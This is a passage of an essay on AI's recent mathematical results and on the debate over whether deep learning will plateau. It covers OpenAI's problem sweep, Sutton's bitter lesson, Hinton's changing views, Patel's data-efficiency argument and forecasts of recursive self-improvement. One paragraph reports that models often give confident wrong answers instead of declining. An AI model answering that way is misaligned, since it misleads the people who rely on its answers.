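OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, caused a similar dispute. In September the company announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that solutions can "blow up", and Quanta Magazine reported the result under the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the proof covers fluids with an added outside force, a version that mathematicians expected to be much easier than the prize problem.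 Two human researchers were already working on the problem when OpenAI assigned its agents to it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. When people and machines pursue the same problem at once, outsiders can't easily tell how much the machines contributed.

### Four thousand problems

OpenAI's release of October 2026 gives a rough idea of how often a model fails, which single successes don't show. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, with a solution or some progress on about 9% of the problems. Most of the problems received a single prompt, as Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI*, so the people involved did little beyond choosing the questions. About half of the manuscripts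 were unverified at release, and Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error.

A 9% success rate on research problems is remarkable, but it doesn't measure original discovery. Some of the 372 results are partial, and as with the Erdős list, someone may have solved the more obscure problems long ago in a forgotten paper.

One problem provides some evidence against that explanation. Two players who win a game 90% of the time have about a 0.003% chance of winning all of 100 separate rounds. If they receive all the questions at once and share quantum particles that let them coordinate, their chance of winning every round could fall much more slowly as the number of rounds grows. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at least as fast as some power of the number of rounds, but left open whether it falls exponentially. OpenAI's model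 proved that it does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he had tried GPT 5.5 on the problem a month earlier without much progress. If the literature had already contained a proof, Yuen would probably have known about it, and GPT 5.5 might well have found it.

The manuscripts are often hard to read. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and said she had to ask a model to assemble basic claims scattered throughout it. Aaronson noted the day after the release that people had understood almost none of the proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November, came as about 17 million lines of Lean code and a short note. A computer can confirm that such a proof is correct, but someone has to understand it before anyone can judge how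 original it is.

### How checking turns familiar steps into new results

A model can produce something new from familiar steps if it makes many attempts and has a way to reject the bad ones. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and for each step the model can generate ten standard moves, only one of which works. Most of the ten billion possible sequences have never appeared in print, and a model that wrote out whole proofs at random would need about ten billion attempts on average to find the right one.

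If a model is searching for a ten-step proof with ten options at each step, and it can check each step before going on to the next, it needs at most 100 attempts. In real proofs, a step can be valid and still lead nowhere, but intermediate results help in the same way. In the Aaronson–Ambainis run, the models stated several smaller theorems and proved them separately, and each one reduced what was left to find.

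The check shows whether a particular combination of moves works, which is information the training data lacks. Every move may be in a textbook even when the resulting theorem is new. Human mathematicians also try standard moves, abandon most of them and keep what works, so working this way doesn't by itself make a discovery unoriginal.

Checking can show that a statement is true but not that anyone should care about it. People had posed all the main problems described here. A partial exception is a by-product of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, in which the matching argument yields a stronger form of the Poincaré inequality that Blanc and colleagues consider "of independent interest". But this result came out of work on a problem that people had posed in 2008.

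### A model that has read nothing after 1930

A key idea might still have been in the companies' training data, which outsiders can't search. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Nick Levine, Alec Radford and David Duvenaud (whom Somers had quoted in 2017) avoided most of this doubt by training a model only on English text published before 1931 and testing it on something people invented later. The model has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens.

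One of their tests was computer programming. No digital computers existed in 1930, so the model's training data contained no programs. The researchers put example Python functions in the prompt and asked the model to write others. It did far worse than a similar model trained on the modern web, although larger versions did better than smaller ones. Its correct answers were either very short programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward through the alphabet. The model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

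That step is tiny but correct, in a language the model had seen only in the prompt, and it suggests that the model had learned something general about reversing an operation. The rest of the results fit the critics' view that models stay close to their examples. The test is only weak evidence about the models behind this year's proofs, though, since DeepSeek-V4 trained on more than 100 times as much text. The old data also included some later material, and the model had learned a few facts about the Second World War.

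Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a much harder version, training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models need. It would be remarkable if the model succeeded, although a strict critic could still point out that Einstein built his theory with a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854.

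## Whether the present methods will stop improving

A method is exhausted when further work on it brings little improvement. We can't predict when that will happen from the method's age or from diminishing returns alone, because deep learning has always had diminishing returns. In the scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, ten times more compute removed 19% of a transformer's loss above its floor. If the loss starts 1.00 above the floor, three tenfold increases bring it to 0.81, 0.66 and 0.53. Each step gains less than the one before and takes ten times as much compute, but progress continues until nobody can pay for the next step or find the data for it.

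### Two forecasts of a plateau

Somers didn't say when progress might plateau or how to measure it, so no single result could prove him wrong. Still, a reader in 2017 would have expected progress to slow within a few years unless somebody found an idea as important as backpropagation. The transformer, arguably such an idea, had been published three months before his article. But engineers train it with backpropagation, so the old method could support far more progress than he suspected.

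Marcus was more specific in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), where he argued that the field might already be close to the limits of scaling. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which he did not consider comprehension, and they are only observed trends that could end. He also cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which added size had begun to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When he and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die.

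He still proposed combining deep learning with symbol manipulation. His new evidence was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

The forecast failed most clearly on reasoning. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, Phan and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8%, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the newer model could use tools and the exam's makers had chosen questions that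 the models of the time got wrong.

Scores can rise this fast without any sudden change in the method. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time, but at 99.9% per step it will succeed 37% of the time. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, described a similar effect in a discussion that 张 summarises in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (2026). He said that during reinforcement learning, success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, while the average over many tasks looks like steady progress. A score that stays flat on a hard test or levels off just below 100% is therefore poor evidence that the methods have stopped improving.

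Marcus was closer to right about pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell for almost three years after GPT-4, and the reasoning models that kept the company's progress going learned partly from automatic checkers, which are symbolic programs. Marcus deserves some credit if he meant that enlarging GPT-3 would not be enough by itself, but the title made the broader claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

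Optimists made bad forecasts too. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. More than five years later, Marcus could write that not one radiologist had lost their job to a machine. (The two statements aren't quite opposites, because a program could read scans better than a doctor and still be unable to do the rest of the doctor's work.)

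### Complaints that still hold

Models still give wrong answers with confidence. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, to 59% of the questions it didn't get right. The firm's October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates cover only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a model that knew 60 answers out of 100 and guessed on 59% of the rest would get about 24 wrong. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. But the rates range from 4% to 59% among models that all learn by backpropagation, which suggests that how often a model guesses depends heavily on how a company trains it. Guessing is a serious fault in 2026, but it doesn't look like a fixed limit of deep learning.

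Marcus also complained that nobody could explain why a network made a particular decision. That is still largely true, since researchers haven't even settled how language models add. His point about unfamiliar games is weaker than it was, because GPT-6 Astra worked out nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those games are small, though, and *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still names people's speed at mastering a new video game as one of their main advantages over AI.

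### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computation keeps getting cheaper, so even an old method keeps improving if it can use more of it, while a method built on human expertise improves only as fast as people can add more expertise.

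In 1997, a program defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what good players understand. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton thinks that building human knowledge into AI systems always helps at first, then stops helping, and finally holds researchers back. In his account, specialised methods are the ones that plateau. Backpropagation is a general method, so its long use fits this pattern and is no reason to expect it to plateau.

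Nobody can tell from Sutton's bitter lesson which general method will win. The LSTM was also general, but the transformer overtook it by making better use of extra compute. Another method could overtake the transformer in the same way. Sutton chose his examples knowing how they had turned out, and he has since called the lesson an observation about one period of history that need not apply to the next 70 years.

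His categories are also open to dispute. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. Marcus counts this search as symbol manipulation, which makes AlphaGo a success for hybrids. Sutton counts search as one of the two general methods that scale, along with learning, so he and Marcus disagree mainly about how to classify what worked.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

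Sutton doesn't see *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for building ever larger language models, though many people took it as one. He said in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, but a language model's weights don't change when a user's reply is surprising.

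Sutton doesn't believe engineers can make up for this by teaching a model everything beforehand. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and no training set could include all of them. He therefore expects systems that learn continually from experience to overtake language models, which depend on human text, and this would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

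Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for such learning, because it gets enough answers right for reinforcement learning to begin. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started from human knowledge, but in practice those who did became attached to it. AlphaGo Zero's success without human games supports him. In mathematics the evidence favours Patel, because models that started from human text have proved famous conjectures and nobody has achieved anything comparable starting from random weights. Sutton could accept this, because he thinks mathematics differs from acting in the world, where consequences have to be learned rather than computed from assumptions.

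He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) reports that Sutton considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence and wants to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network learned earlier. Sutton calls it "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that occasionally resets a few little-used units to random weights while ordinary backpropagation trains the rest. His proposed successor to the language model therefore still relies on backpropagation, the method that Somers thought might be nearly used up.

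Others still find forgetting a practical problem. O'Neill said that a model that learns by imitating examples loses general abilities after several hundred small updates for a single company. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, said in the same discussion that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why companies keep starting again with a new one. This plateau is real, but it affects individual networks, and companies get past it by starting again.

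### Hinton's changing views

Hinton said in 2017 that he would throw backpropagation away and that major progress would probably require entirely new methods. He hoped for "some graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything I have said", as quoted on Slashdot.

Geoffrey Hinton was already working on a new idea of his own, the capsule. Neurons in the brain's cortex form vertical columns as well as layers, and he thought the columns help us recognise an object from different angles. A capsule is his artificial version of a column, a group of units that represents part of an object together with its position and orientation. A network of capsules could recognise a tilted face by checking that the eyes and mouth were tilted by the same amount. Capsules had not yet improved his networks much, but he told MIT Technology Review that the theory "just has to be right". Language models later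 used the transformer instead.

By May 2023 Hinton had dropped his long-held assumption that computer models were less powerful than the brain. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports his point that models have far fewer connections than a person has, yet contain about a thousand times as much knowledge. Hinton concluded that backpropagation might be a better way of learning than the brain's, though its difference from the brain had troubled him in 2017. He also noted that many copies of a model can share whatever one of them learns, while people have to teach one another slowly.

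He changed his mind because of how well language models performed, not because of a discovery about the brain. "A thousand times" is only a rough guess, and the comparison leaves out how much text the models needed for training.

| | Connections or weights | Words or tokens of language | Connections per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person aged 18 | about 100 trillion | about 200 million | 500,000 |
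| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 0.05 |

A synapse, the connection between two neurons, isn't the same as a weight, so the last column is only a rough guide. But it suggests that Hinton could be right about how much a network stores in each connection, and that a network could still learn very little from each example.

### A million times more data

The strongest surviving criticism of current methods is that they need far more data than a person does, which Somers illustrated by comparing Susannah with the 40 million hot dogs. In June 2026, Patel updated the comparison for language models in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million words over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls nearly a million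 times more.

A ratio of a million is the top of the range. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times a person's total, and DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion would be 165,000 times. The ratio also leaves out how much a model and a person each learn. A language model learns dozens of languages and much of what people have written about law, medicine and programming, while an 18-year-old learns only a little of this material.

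Patel's comparisons of single skills avoid some of this difficulty. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years of moving around in the world count as practice. Companies hire hundreds of experts for each office skill they want a model to learn, including people who convert old documents into polished Word files. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may try it hundreds or thousands of times.

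Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because a score contains little information. A right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit, and if the model succeeds 1% of the time, it provides about 0.08 bits on average. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the gain from the longest chains of reasoning at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Millidge replies that the one bit is the information that matters. A model that imitates a worked solution has to match every token, including many that have nothing to do with why the solution is correct.

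### Objections to the comparison

A common reply is that evolution trained the brain for hundreds of millions of years before any child was born. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to contain the result of that training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but its three billion letters would fit in about 0.75 gigabytes, since each is one of four possibilities. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. But evolution could have found a very good learning procedure, which takes much less space to describe than everything a person learns with it. If so, the efficiency of human learning shows that a better procedure exists, but engineers still have to find it.

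Children also learn from what they see and touch. In talks in 2025, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain around 2 megabytes a second. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as all the text a large language model reads, so by this count there is no gap. Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent. This is a good argument against the idea that vision explains human intelligence, but a blind child still hears, and both blind and deaf children touch things and move around.

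Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so perhaps models only need to be as big as the brain. Patel tests this with the Chinchilla scaling law. In a model with the best division of compute between size and data, limited size causes about 45% of the loss above the floor and limited data causes the other 55%. An infinitely large model would eliminate the 45%. The part caused by limited data could then grow by a factor of 1/0.55, or 1.82, before the total got any worse. This part shrinks in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.28, so the model could manage with

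1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is tiny beside even the lowest estimate of the gap. The calculation applies only to enlarging current designs, and it stretches a fitted formula far beyond the experiments behind it.

A better objection is that pretraining is the wrong thing to compare with a person's learning. O'Neill accepts the gap in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, but thinks it measures "the wrong loop". A commenter in *The sample efficiency black hole* (posted by crescit_eundo, 2026), a forum thread about Patel's essay, argued that the fair comparison is with learning from examples in the prompt, where one or a few may be enough. GPT-6 Astra's quick mastery of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 supports this. But what a model learns this way takes up space in the prompt that a long job may need for other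 things, and it disappears at the end of the session unless somebody saves it, whereas a person who learns a game still knows it days later.

Efficiency may also matter less for machines because companies can spread the cost of training over many uses. A skill that costs a billion dollars to teach costs only one dollar per session if a model uses it in a billion sessions. A model has to learn medicine only once, while every new doctor has to go through medical school. Patel accepts this argument for common tasks. The argument doesn't apply to a task that only one firm has, or to a rare disease that only a few hundred patients have ever had, because no amount of money will produce more examples.

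### Who thinks new ideas are necessary

Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton all think something important is missing from present methods. Sutskever's reason is that models generalise poorly compared with people. LeCun thinks text contains too little about the physical world, and he wants systems that learn from video to predict abstract features of what will happen next instead of individual pixels. Sutton wants systems that keep learning after training ends. All three have founded companies to pursue alternatives, which gives them a stake in the argument, though they may well have founded the companies because they already held these views.

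The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects a lot of progress, but of a more ordinary kind. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be better than any human at the engineering that large training runs require. He expects this to make it far easier for researchers to test changes, but doubts that it will make models "dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would then become scarcer than the engineering skill to test them.

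O'Neill describes how progress could stop altogether if further improvement requires a new basic technology that current AI is unable to invent. He distinguishes research towards a measurable goal from research whose goal nobody can specify in advance. His example of the second kind is Alec Radford's decision at OpenAI to train a model to predict large amounts of text while DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. Radford was following a hunch, and nobody yet knows whether an AI could have a comparable one.

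### Whether AI can find the missing ideas

Patel gave a different answer in November 2026. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He hasn't withdrawn his criticism of AI's sample efficiency, and he still says GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he thinks AI systems with this weakness will be able to do the research that removes it.

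The speed of progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. Models are now very good at well-defined problems, even if they rarely produce important new questions. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, where the purpose is partly to understand. It matters less to an AI company, which mostly wants a training recipe that works and can check one by measuring the loss on text the model hasn't seen. Patel also cites the evaluators at METR, who spent three months inside Anthropic. They found that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI.

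John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, has a similar forecast. He expects that in three or four years AI will surpass top experts at all intellectual work done on a computer. But he has noticed that each new model impresses people at first and seems dull after some use. He thinks this may happen more times than people expect because models still lack judgement.

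The researcher Cindy Wu objected to Patel's argument, saying that choosing what to measure is most of the work. A company can train a model to raise almost any score, but the model may not become more useful. Patel answered that good general measures already exist, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. His essay on data gives another reason for caution. If progress depends on hundreds of experts for every skill, clever research alone won't replace them. He now thinks AI can do much of their work too. The text collections in his study with Han improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, neither of which required experts in other fields.

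In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. His median date for full automation is 2040. An intelligence explosion would require each round of better AI to speed up research enough to produce the next, even with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, and he doesn't think the evidence for this is strong enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50% and expects limitations such as data inefficiency to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

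Much of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appeared only at large scale, which supports Erdil on one point. If the next important idea is similar, AI researchers could think of it quickly but still need very large training runs to find out that it was important. But most of the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun came from fairly obvious changes that anyone could test in minutes, and AI systems could make thousands of those.

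Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence will probably arrive in 2027. Erdil expects that year to bring AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and robots that can fold laundry at about the speed of a person.
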